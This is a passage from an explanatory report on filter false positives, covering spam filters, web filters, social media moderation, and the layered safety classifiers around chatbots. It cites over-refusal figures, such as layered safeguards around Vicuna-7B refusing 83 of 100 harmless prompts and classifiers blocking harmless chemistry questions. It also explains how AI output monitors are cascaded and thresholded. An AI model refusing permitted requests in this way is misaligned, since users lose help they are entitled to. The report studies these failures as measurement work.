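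|---|---|---|---|
| Personal messages | 51% | 0 | 135 |
| Delivery notices from mail servers | 17% | 0 | 13 |
| News digests | 14% | 6 | 10 |
| Mailing lists | 13% | 6 | 78 |
| Receipts, itineraries, passwords | 4% | 7 | 37 |
| First messages from strangers | 1% | 2 | 15 |
| Advertising from known companies | under 1% | 6 | 7 |
| Total | | 27 | 295 |

The four best set-ups lost no personal messages, although these made up half the mail. Receipts and similar messages were 4% of the mail but a quarter of the losses, which makes sense because receipts and welcome advertisements share much of their vocabulary and layout with spam. Even CRM114 lost only about 3% of personal messages, compared with roughly 10% of receipts and similar messages.

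Cormack and Lynam suggest that the messages most at risk may be less critical. This seems true of newsletters, but less so of passwords and travel bookings, and a first message from a stranger might be a job offer. The figures for rare genres are uncertain because a genre with a 1% share would have appeared only three or four times in the sample of 352. The set-ups also all processed the same person's mail, so the 27 losses may include some messages more than once.

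The recipient in the study had started using a filter in 2002 after overlooking two important messages among bursts of spam. People also miss legitimate messages, so a filter that blocks a few may still reduce the total number that go unread.

### Campaign email in the 2020 election

Spam filtering can become a political issue when lost emails are grouped by sender instead of genre. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) opened 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and subscribed them to the mailing lists of 236 candidates in the 2020 US election. They collected 318,108 emails between July and November that year.

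In the 66 accounts that the researchers left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of emails from Republican candidates to spam but 8.2% of those from Democrats. Outlook marked 95.8% of Democratic emails and 75.4% of Republican ones as spam, and Yahoo also marked a larger share of Democratic emails, by 14.2 percentage points. The age, ethnicity and gender that the researchers assigned to the accounts made no difference.

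Iqbal and colleagues tested whether Republican campaigns wrote emails that looked more like spam. They paired Republican emails with Democratic ones that had similar features, such as length, links and words in capitals. They also paired emails by their vocabulary on six groups of topics, including fundraising and political issues. Gmail's gap remained above 40 percentage points in every comparison.

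So differences in the measured features don't explain most of the gap. But the researchers could match emails only on what they could see in them, not on the sender's reputation with Google or the number of other users who had reported its mail, so the remaining gap doesn't show that Gmail penalised emails for being Republican. They acknowledge that the filters may have learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam, and say they have no reason to believe that any company created the bias deliberately.

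User behaviour strongly affected Gmail's filtering. Iqbal and colleagues used separate accounts to test three habits. Reading every email changed almost nothing. Repeatedly moving all the campaign mail in the spam folder to the inbox cut Gmail's spam rate to 5.3% for Republican emails and to zero for Democratic ones. Moving everything from the inbox to spam raised the rates to 83.9% and 54.2%. Outlook barely responded to either correction. An active Gmail user could therefore remove most of the gap between the parties, but few people check their spam folders often, and undecided voters have little reason to retrieve campaign emails.

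Whether these percentages are false positive rates depends on the definition of spam. Cormack and Lynam (2005), in *TREC 2005 Spam Track*, count mail as spam only if it was sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship to the recipient. The accounts had subscribed to every list, so by that definition none of the campaign mail was spam and every block was an error. But Iqbal and colleagues note that Google defines spam as whatever the user doesn't want. An account that never opens or moves mail gives little indication of what its owner wants, so under Google's definition the percentages show only how often the filters flagged mail.

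The New York Post story *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports a more recent study by Cameron Ellis of the University of Iowa and Lars Powell of the University of Alabama. They estimated how many first-time donations the Republican fundraising platform WinRed would normally have received during two periods in 2025 when filters were catching its emails. From the end of June to mid-September, first-time donations were 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. That period ended when Google stopped using a popular blocklist that, according to the Post, had wrongly flagged the emails.

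Across both periods, Ellis and Powell estimate the loss at 142,126 first-time donations worth $117 million. That is more than $800 per missing donation, so the dollar total presumably includes later gifts that the same donors were assumed to make, and it depends heavily on that assumption. The approach is still valuable because it estimates what recipients would have done with the blocked messages, which an error rate cannot do.

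On September 8, 2026, Google began a programme that lets qualifying candidates, parties and political committees avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering. Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails*, reports that they must verify their identity, meet security requirements and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. The programme should reduce wrongful blocks for those senders but increase unwanted mail for some recipients. It does not help small charities or clubs whose newsletters the filter catches for similar reasons.

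### Health sites behind pornography filters

Since 2000, US law has required schools and libraries that receive certain federal funds to block online pornography, but each institution can choose how strict its filter is. In 2002, Richardson and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study in the medical journal JAMA on how that choice affected people looking for health information. They tested six popular filters at three levels of strictness, using searches on 24 health issues, according to California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds*.

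The table shows average results. The figures for sexual health come from narrower sets of searches, and the range at the intermediate setting covers the terms "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay".

| Setting | All health sites blocked | Sexual-health sites blocked | Pornography blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | about 9% | 87% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20–27% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | about half | 91% |

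Moving web filters from the intermediate to the most restrictive setting blocked 1 more of every 100 pornographic sites, but 19 more of every 100 health sites. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002), a summary by the foundation that sponsored the study, reasonably concludes that filters can block pornography without blocking much health information, as long as they aren't on their strictest settings.

That conclusion fits sexual health less well than health information as a whole. Even on the least restrictive setting, which few of the surveyed institutions had chosen, the filters blocked sexual-health sites about six times as often as health sites in general. The Advocate (2002) reports that the blocked pages included one on sexually transmitted diseases from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and one on birth control from the Food and Drug Administration. Teenagers were among those most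 likely to need such pages and to be using a school computer.

In *Parents' Survey*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Tutor (2025) states that filters can still block too much information on medical treatment, drugs and alcohol, and relationships. The report draws on a survey of 1,001 parents who use filtering software. A survey can't establish an error rate, and Tutor's main complaint is that filters miss too much obscene material.

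### Stark's estimates for the courts

The health study covered only topics chosen in advance, so it couldn't estimate how much of the whole web the filters wrongly blocked. A lawsuit over the Child Online Protection Act of 1998 created a need for such an estimate. The act made it a crime for commercial websites to let minors see sexual material deemed harmful to them. To defend it, the Department of Justice had to show that less restrictive measures, such as filters on home computers, would not work as well. The department commissioned a study for which Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, produced the samples and analysis.

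According to Stark's notes, *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, the study drew random pages from Google's and MSN's search indexes. It also used the results of a random sample of real searches on AOL, MSN and Yahoo, and the results of the 685 most popular queries on another service. A team led by Paul Mewett sorted 63,105 working pages by content. Stark then drew random samples of the pages with no nudity or reference to sex, and Mewett's team ran the filters on them.

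| Filter setting | Adult pages missed, Google index | Clean pages blocked, Google index | Clean pages blocked, sampled searches | Clean pages blocked, popular searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Mature Teen | 8.9% | 22.6% | 12.5% | 19.6% |
| McAfee Young Teen | 16.1% | 12.4% | 20.7% | 32.8% |
| SafeEyes | 16.2% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 16.5% |
| Norton Custom | 58.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 2.9% |

AOL and Norton show the familiar trade-off between missing adult pages and blocking clean ones. In Google's index, McAfee and SafeEyes missed almost the same share of adult pages, but McAfee blocked nearly four times as many clean ones, so a filter can block many more clean pages without catching noticeably more adult ones.

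The choice of test pages mattered just as much. SafeEyes wrongly blocked 3.3% of the clean pages in Google's index but 16.5% of the clean pages returned by popular searches. Anyone who tested it only on random pages from the index would have greatly underestimated how often users ran into wrongful blocks.

The number of clean pages blocked for every adult page also depended on the sample. For AOL's filter, it was 22 or 23 in the search indexes, where 1.1% of pages were adult, but about 1.1 in the popular search results, where 14.1% were adult.

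In the trial ruling, *Final Adjudication*, Judge Reed (2007) rejected the study's figures for wrongly blocked pages because some filters could not be set to block only sexual material. For example, AOL's setting for older teenagers was also meant to block violence, so the study counted a blocked page about violence as an error even though the filter was working as intended. Reed also considered missed pornography the more important error in this case, partly because parents can add a wrongly blocked site to a list of allowed ones. He concluded that filters generally block about 95% of sexually explicit material and struck down the law.

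Reed's objection to the error rates is sound, especially for AOL's high figure. But the study could also understate the rates, because its tests for wrongful blocks left out 890 pages that the team had classed as neither clean nor adult entertainment. These included pages that showed nudity in an artistic or educational context, and they are probably the legitimate pages that a pornography filter is most likely to block. The figures therefore don't show how the filters treated art or sex education, and combining them with the health study's figures wouldn't fill that gap.

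### What carries over to output filters

A test of an output filter could use most of this design. It would need harmless drafts on many topics, with enough per topic to give stable rates, because an average of 1.4% can hide a rate of 9% on the topic that matters most. If the provider stores the filter's scores, it can calculate both error rates at several thresholds from the same drafts, as the Spam Track did. The provider should label the drafts according to its written policy, to avoid the problem with AOL's filter, and keep the borderline ones in the test.

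The error weights need more adjustment because spam researchers assumed that a missed message was a minor nuisance, but a missed answer could contain usable instructions for a weapon. If a provider thinks that missing a prohibited answer is 99 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, λ is 1/99 and the same formula gives a threshold of 1%. The filter should then block a draft that has a 98% chance of being harmless. This weighting can justify a wide safety margin for a few very dangerous subjects, but not for rude language or embarrassing names, where a miss does much less harm.

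Output filters also make errors harder to undo. An email user can look in the spam folder, and a parent can unblock a website. The blocked page still exists, so a researcher can open it on another computer and check whether the filter was right. A chatbot user usually can't see or retrieve the suppressed draft, and a second attempt or a fallback model's answer may not match it. The user also can't tell the filter that the draft was harmless. In Gmail, that kind of correction reduced the share of Republican emails marked as spam from 67.6% to 5.3%.

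## Whose posts platform moderation removes by mistake

The study of campaign email grouped lost messages by sender. Researchers who study social media have done the same for much larger groups, such as conservatives, transgender people and Palestinians, who have all complained that platforms remove too many of their posts. Several of these groups do seem to lose more posts than other groups. It is much harder to say whether the filter, the rules or the group's own conduct is responsible.

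### Three causes of an uneven removal rate

A group may lose more posts because it breaks the rules more often. The rules may also affect the group more, for example by prohibiting something its members have a particular reason to post. Or the platform may mistakenly remove more of the group's permitted posts.

In an invented example, four groups each publish 10,000 posts, and the filter catches 90% of those that break the rules.

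| | Posts that break the rules | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Removal rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 100 | 90 | 99 | 1.9% | 1% |
| More rule-breaking | 300 | 270 | 97 | 3.7% | 1% |
| A rule that weighs more | 300 | 270 | 97 | 3.7% | 1% |
| More errors | 100 | 90 | 277 | 3.7% | 2.8% |

The last three groups each lose 367 posts, almost twice as many as the comparison group, but only one of them has a higher false positive rate. The rows for rule-breaking and for a heavier rule are identical, so measures of error can't distinguish them. Someone has to read the rule and decide whether it is fair. If 200 of the 300 prohibited posts are photos of bare chests that the rules would allow from men, the women who posted them may have good reason to complain even though the filter applied the policy correctly.

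To separate the causes, researchers need to know what the removed posts contained and how the rules applied to them. Calculating an error rate also requires data on the permitted posts that stayed up, and researchers outside the platforms rarely have either set of information.

### What conservative, transgender and Black users lost

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, came closer than most to identifying whose posts are removed by mistake, because they asked users directly. In autumn 2020 they surveyed 909 adults in the United States about whether, in the past year, a social media site had taken down their content or account for reasons they disagreed with.

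Overall, 29% of participants had lost content. This was more common among transgender participants than cisgender ones (46% vs. 26%), and among conservatives than moderates (34% vs. 25%). After adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics, the odds of losing content were 3.2 times as high for transgender participants as for others, and 1.8 times as high for conservatives as for moderates. Black and white participants didn't differ significantly in lost content, but 16% of Black participants had lost an account, compared with 10% of white participants.

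These figures are only rough guides to removal rates. The analysis did not adjust for how often people post, and someone who posts ten times a day has far more chances to lose a post than someone who posts once a month. The question also left out removals that people accepted as fair, so the results depend on how readily each group disagrees with moderators.

The second survey is more useful for separating the causes. Its 207 participants were conservative, transgender or Black people who had lost content or an account. They described what had happened, and two of the researchers compared their descriptions with the sites' rules. The table shows the share of each group that reported each type of removal. Some participants belonged to more than one group.

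| Type of content removed | Conservative (70) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false information | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Related to Covid-19 | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| Adult content that broke the rules | 14% | 5% | 11% |
| Removed as adult although it followed the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| About racial justice or racism | 1% | 6% | 11% |

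Much of the conservatives' removed content is consistent with their having broken the rules more often. One participant had written that they hated LGBT people, and insisted that this was "just truth". Haimson and colleagues also cite research on YouTube that attributed heavier moderation of comments on right-leaning videos to more misinformation, hate speech and extreme partisanship.

The posts that transgender participants had removed look more like errors. One participant had posted a Tumblr selfie with their chest taped, which they understood the rules to allow. Another had used Facebook to share a link to an educational blog about genital surgery, a context in which Facebook's rules permit nudity. A third had videos of their cats removed, supposedly for sexual content.

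Removals of posts that criticised dominant groups fit the explanation that a rule can affect some groups more than others. One transgender participant lost a post about their own sexual assault that said "Men are trash". A rule that treats attacks on men like attacks on anyone else could prohibit that post, and people with more reason to be angry at men will break such a rule more often. Haimson and colleagues call these posts a grey area because the poster belongs to a group with less power than the target, but anyone who thinks hate speech rules should apply equally to everyone will consider them ordinary violations.

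The same ambiguity affects the conservatives' posts about Covid-19. One participant had shared a video of doctors who objected to negative press coverage of the drug hydroxychloroquine. The removal was correct under the platform's policy if that policy prohibited the video, but a conservative could reply that the policy disproportionately affected people who distrusted official advice. The researchers mostly classed such content as misinformation.

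The researchers never saw the posts, so the results depend heavily on how they judged participants' answers. They describe themselves as politically liberal and say that they centre the concerns of oppressed people. They recorded clearly false information for 14 conservative participants and content of unclear accuracy for only one. For transgender participants, they recorded clearly false information for two and content of unclear accuracy for three. The difference may simply reflect what people posted, but the results would be more convincing if a second team with different politics had coded the same answers without knowing who wrote them.

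Participants also had an incentive to make their posts sound innocent. This can't fully explain the contrast, since conservatives had the same incentive and several still described posts that plainly broke the rules. Better data would probably not reverse the broad pattern, but the survey doesn't show how much each cause contributed. It includes no permitted posts that stayed up, and participants attributed more than a fifth of the content removals to other users acting as moderators rather than to the platform.

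### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

Researchers with access to a platform's own records should be able to do better. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, commissioned the sustainable business consultancy BSR to review its conduct during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. BSR examined internal data and individual cases, interviewed staff and affected users, and published its review in 2022.

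A review of Meta's content moderation found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user, and had missed more prohibited content in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, which helps explain both results, because a classifier removes some legitimate posts along with prohibited ones.

BSR found evidence that the rules affected Palestinians more. Meta prohibited praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups. The list draws on US terrorist designations, which focus disproportionately on Muslims. It included Hamas, which governed Gaza, and the policy made no exception for praising Hamas as a government. A Gaza resident who praised a public service run by Hamas could therefore break a rule that few Israelis would have reason to break. Meta also penalised violations of this policy especially severely.

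BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, partly because their training data repeated the mistakes of reviewers who didn't understand it. Meta may also have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. A worker at an outside contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and added #AlAqsa to a blocklist. The hashtag disappeared from search results while people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

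A wrongful removal could also affect a user's later posts, much as one block can move a chatbot user to a weaker model. Meta gave users strikes for posts it had removed in error, and these strikes could make their other posts less visible. Users who didn't appeal kept the strikes.

BSR identified heavier rules and likely sources of error, but it couldn't measure their effects. It had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules. Its comparison of wrongful removals adjusted for the number of speakers rather than the number of permitted posts, so part of the gap could reflect how much people posted during the crisis. BSR published no error rates because the data did not meet the standard for formal disclosure.

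In a final update, Meta (2025) reported that since November 2024 it had prioritized sending Arabic content to moderators likely to understand its dialect. The company expects this to reduce errors, but the update doesn't give error rates from before and after the change.

### Hateful and harmless messages on Twitch

Researchers can identify a filter's errors without a platform's records if they choose the posts themselves. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a tool on the livestreaming site Twitch that screens viewers' chat messages and sends suspicious ones to the streamer's moderators. They set its filters for discrimination and slurs to the maximum, opened streams that only they could see, and used bots to send more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets.

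| Dataset | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| Overall | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod missed nearly four fifths of the hateful messages. On DynaHate, a dataset of messages written to fool classifiers, it blocked harmless messages as often as hateful ones, so its decisions were no better than chance.

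Swearing explains much of this. About 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages that AutoMod blocked contained profanity, while about 90% of the hateful messages it missed in three of the datasets contained none. The researchers then replaced the group names with slurs in 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, and AutoMod blocked all 110.

Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise prohibited words when the speaker clearly means them as empowering or affectionate. To test this, Shukla and colleagues picked 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs and had GPT-4o write positive, neutral or educational sentences with them, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way." Twitch's AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting, "Some Filtering", and 98.5% at its maximum.

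The researchers chose the phrases by hand because they were sensitive, so 89.5% is not the error rate for supportive messages about minorities in general. AutoMod blocked only 2% of the harmless ToxiGen messages, which are also about minority groups, although the researchers had selected ones that another classifier rated as clearly harmless. AutoMod seems to let most neutral statements about minorities through but to block certain phrases almost regardless of the rest of the sentence.

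Moving from "Some Filtering" to the maximum setting raised the share of hateful messages blocked in the Implicit Hate Corpus only from 6.3% to 6.4%. The same change blocked another 9 of every 100 harmless sentences in the test of sensitive phrases.

People who want to abuse others can also avoid the filter easily by disguising a word, which people who use the same word affectionately have no reason to do. In a test with 50 sensitive phrases, AutoMod blocked every message with the normal spelling, 22% of those with added spaces and 4% of those with some letters replaced by asterisks.

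LGBTQ people often use harsh language in this friendly way. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) studied software that scores the toxicity of text, with drag queens' posts as its example. It draws on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", in which people exchange insults to cope with hostility from others. A classifier that scores the insult without accounting for this purpose can penalise the people it is supposed to protect. The argument is convincing and fits what Sap and colleagues found about African American English, but whether a platform removes a high-scoring post depends on its threshold and on any later review.

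The Twitch audit recorded actual moderation decisions. The researchers chose the messages, so more rule-breaking by some group can't explain the results. But bots sent all the messages, so the audit can't measure how often real members of any group have permitted messages removed.

### A breast-cancer post that the rules allowed

A single case can't establish an error rate, but it can show how an error happened. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, described such a case in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a pink image on Instagram for a breast-cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post without human involvement.

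An automated system removed a breast-cancer awareness post for showing nipples, which the rules explicitly allowed in such posts. The system had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", written in Portuguese on the image. The company, then called Facebook, noticed the false positive only after the Oversight Board took up the case. It restored the post in early December, after the October campaign had ended.

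A rule that was stricter for women and a classifier error both contributed to this removal. The policy restricted female nipples but not male ones, so a classifier that was bad at recognising the exceptions would mainly remove images of women. A more accurate classifier would have left this post up, but women would still have faced a restriction that men did not.

Meta began using better detection of text in images in July 2021. According to its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025), this sent an additional 2,500 items to human reviewers during 30 days in early 2023 that the older system would have removed. That suggests the Brazilian post was far from unique. Reviewers may still have removed some of these items, so the number of prevented errors could be lower than 2,500.

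The Board also recommended that the company continuously check a representative sample of automated removals. This would reveal errors that nobody appeals, and if the sample included enough posts from each group, it could show whose permitted content the company removes most often.

### Meta's estimates of its own mistakes

Meta has since published estimates for its platforms as a whole. In January 2025 it announced that it would try to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, which implies a precision of 80% to 90%. The estimate excluded action against large-scale spam.

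According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company switched off automated systems in the United States that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. For less serious violations, it relied more on users to report posts. Meta says these changes halved its US mistakes by the end of March. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction in weekly mistakes at more than 75%.

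Meta later published global precision figures. Social Media Today quotes them as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91% and 92%, respectively, at the end of June 2026.

Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. The percentage is low because the total includes hundreds of billions of items that Meta left alone. For the same quarter, Nightingale reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

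The number of errors can also change while precision stays the same. If a platform doubles its removals with the same accuracy, twice as many people lose permitted posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025 as consistent, except that the number of false positives more than doubled.

None of these published figures is divided by community, so they don't show whether the groups that Haimson and colleagues surveyed have benefited.

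### The cost of looser filters

A platform can make fewer mistakes simply by removing less, as Social Media Today points out. Suppose a platform makes 100 removals, 15 of them mistaken, then loosens its filters and makes 40, 4 of them mistaken. Mistakes fall by 73% and precision rises from 85% to 90%, but correct removals fall from 85 to 36.

Meta's US figures don't show how much of its improvement came about this way. There are some signs that harmful content increased as a result. Between the end of 2024 and March 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributes the first increase to a spike in bullying posts and the second partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Social Media Today also reports a 20% drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying.

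These changes are small for the average user, but abuse isn't spread evenly. The people whose harmless posts resemble hate speech are often the targets of real hate speech, and they may lose protection when a platform raises its threshold for removal. In some of the datasets that Shukla and colleagues used, AutoMod missed 98% of the hate aimed at people with mental disabilities. BSR found that Meta failed to remove incitement against Israelis during the same weeks it wrongly removed Palestinians' posts. Relying more on user reports also means that someone, often the target, has to see the abuse before the platform acts.

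A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, so the trade-off between them isn't fixed. Meta reports that it used language models to cut the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. Meta's overall precision on Facebook was still about 91%.

To find out whether particular communities have gained or lost, Meta would have to measure both the abuse aimed at each community and the wrongful removal of its members' posts. BSR had recommended that Meta track the prevalence of antisemitic, Islamophobic, anti-Arab and homophobic content separately. In December 2025, Meta said it would take no further action on that recommendation, citing limited resources and other priorities.

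## How errors add up when filters are layered

Meta reduced its mistakes partly by requiring several layers of review before some removals. But chatbot providers often place several filters around a model and let any one of them block an answer. Adding a layer normally reduces wrongful blocks under Meta's arrangement and increases them in a chatbot. The size of the change depends on whether the layers make the same mistakes.

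### When any filter can block

Suppose a chatbot has five filters, and each wrongly blocks 0.2% of allowed answers. The combined false positive rate is at least as high as the highest single rate, 0.2%, because the other filters can't undo a block. It is at most the sum of the rates, 1.0%, which it reaches only if no two filters block the same allowed answer.

If five filters each wrongly block 0.2% of allowed answers and their errors are independent, an allowed answer has a 0.998⁵, or 99.0%, chance of passing all five. Together, the filters then wrongly block about 1.0% of allowed answers. If all five err on exactly the same answers, the combined rate stays at 0.2%.

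Shared errors therefore lower the total number of wrongly blocked answers, but they can concentrate the losses on a few topics or people. Suppose the chatbot produces 100,000 allowed answers, 1,000 of them about toxicology, and each filter wrongly blocks 200 answers.

| Where the errors fall | Allowed answers lost | Combined rate | Rate for toxicology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently across all topics | 996 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
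| Independently, but only within toxicology | 672 | 0.67% | 67% |
| On the same 200 toxicology answers | 200 | 0.2% | 20% |

The combined rate is a third lower in the second row than in the first, but toxicologists lose two thirds of their answers. A provider that looked only at the combined rate would think the second set of filters was better.

### Whether filters make the same mistakes

Layered filters are likely to share some errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found that models' errors are particularly correlated when they share algorithms, training data or an underlying foundation model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable language models also make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for their accuracy. If a provider builds several filters from one family of language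 models and uses the same training examples, many of them will therefore probably fail on the same text.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured the overlap for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open-weight model. They sent 100 harmless prompts through each safeguard separately and then through all seven together. They counted any unanswered prompt as a false refusal, whether a filter blocked it or the model refused.

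| Test | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| The strictest single safeguard | 39 |
| At least one safeguard, each tested separately | 60 |
| Expected if the safeguards erred independently | 81 |
| All seven running together | 83 |

The 60 is well below the expected 81, so the safeguards' errors overlap. Part of this overlap comes from the model itself, which refuses 8 of the prompts without any safeguard. The calculation behind the 81 counts these refusals against all seven safeguards. Counting them only once lowers the expected figure to about 68, so the safeguards themselves share fewer errors than the table suggests.

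More surprisingly, the full set of safeguards refused 83 prompts, 23 more than the 60 that at least one safeguard refused alone. If the safeguards did nothing except block, the full set would have refused exactly those 60. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to two safeguards that change how the model answers. One adds instructions that make the model more likely to refuse, and the other sends the model several copies of the prompt with random characters changed and goes with the majority of its responses. Other safeguards then check a process that these two have already altered.

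This test was small, and few people would use a chatbot that refused 83% of harmless prompts, but it shows that the usual arithmetic can fail when one layer changes what another checks. A provider should measure the error rate of the complete system, even if it has tested each part.

### When two filters have to agree

In a simple cascade, the system blocks an answer only if a first classifier flags it and a second, which uses more compute, confirms the flag. The combined false positive rate is the share of legitimate answers that the first classifier flags, multiplied by the share of those that the second one blocks.

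The second share is easy to get wrong. Suppose the first classifier in a cascade flags 10% of allowed answers, and the second would block 1% of all allowed answers if it ran alone. Multiplying these gives a combined rate of 0.1%, but that assumes their errors are independent. The second classifier receives only answers that already look suspicious, so it might block 5% of them, for a combined rate of 0.5%. If the first classifier flags every allowed answer that the second would block, the combined rate is 1%. Shared errors therefore raise the combined rate in a cascade, but lower it when any filter can block an answer on its own.

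A cascade also misses every prohibited answer that either classifier misses. Providers compensate by setting a low threshold for the first classifier, which uses less compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that this stage can tolerate more false positives because the system passes flagged exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them.

### Anthropic's published refusal rates

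Anthropic has built both arrangements and published refusal rates for each. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used an input classifier and an output classifier, either of which could block an exchange. They trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and restricted content.

The output classifier updates its score with every token and can block at any of them, so even this single filter is a long series of checks. The later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages a probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word is less likely to end an answer.

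Sharma and colleagues chose the two thresholds together, trying many combinations and keeping only those that met limits on the whole system's false positive rate. For example, on real multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to that rate. This is better than giving each filter its own limit, because users experience the combined rate.

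Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the request and the rest of the conversation. They then built a cascade to reduce the computation required. In the final version, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier.

The published rates for these systems measure different things.

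| System | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype, all CBRN weapons | about 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved 2025 version, all CBRN weapons | 1.74% | Reported false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved 2025 version, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | Increase over the model's own refusals, in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| 2026 probe and classifier, all CBRN weapons | 0.05% | All queries refused, in traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

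(CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

The 0.38% increase is about 19 conversations in the sample, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that it was not statistically significant. The 0.05% comes from running the final system in shadow mode from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, although a caption in the same paper gives the period as the first week after deployment. This rate counts all flags, including any correct refusals. If nearly all the traffic was legitimate, as seems likely, the false positive rate for these weapons filters can't have been much above 0.05%.

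Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and calls it an 87% drop from the original system. The 87% figure compares a total with an increase, queries with conversations, and a filter for four kinds of weapons with a filter for one. Cunningham and colleagues give a fairer comparison, which includes their own version of the older design.

| System | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
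|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 |

By this measure, the final system refuses about a third less than the older design, rather than 87% less. It refuses more than the cascade of two classifiers but uses about an eighth of the compute.

The exchange classifier refused about half as often as the separate classifiers, although the researchers had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. This is some evidence that judging an answer in the context of its conversation reduces wrongful blocks, a question that the studies of word-based errors left open. The evidence isn't conclusive, because switching to the exchange classifier also removed a filter that could block on its own. The two systems guarded different models in testing, so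 their traffic may have differed too.

The final system refuses only about 1 in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passes on, which make up 5.5% of traffic. But it can refuse an exchange even when the two filters disagree, because it uses a weighted average of their log-odds, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier. Suppose the probe puts the chance of harm at 98% (log-odds of about 4) and the classifier puts it at 2% (about −4). The weighted average is 0.4, or a 60% chance of harm, so with a threshold of 50% the system would block the exchange even though the classifier rated it as almost certainly harmless.

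This matters for scientists because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In a strict cascade, those extra flags would mostly use more computing time. Here the scores are combined, so a mistaken probe score also pushes the final decision towards a block. The researchers had good reason to combine them, since this caught more harmful content than either part alone at the same refusal rate on WildChat.

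The averages also hide large differences between topics. Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on 1,000 WildChat queries about chemistry. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the share they added in general traffic. The researchers treated these queries as benign but selected them only for being about chemistry, so a few of the blocks may have been correct.

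The false positive rate on exam questions was 1.5% for the chemistry part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% for the chemistry part of GPQA, a much more advanced test. Larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives while catching the same share of harmful content, so filters built on newer models should be better at distinguishing advanced chemistry from weapons work.

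### From one exchange to a whole session

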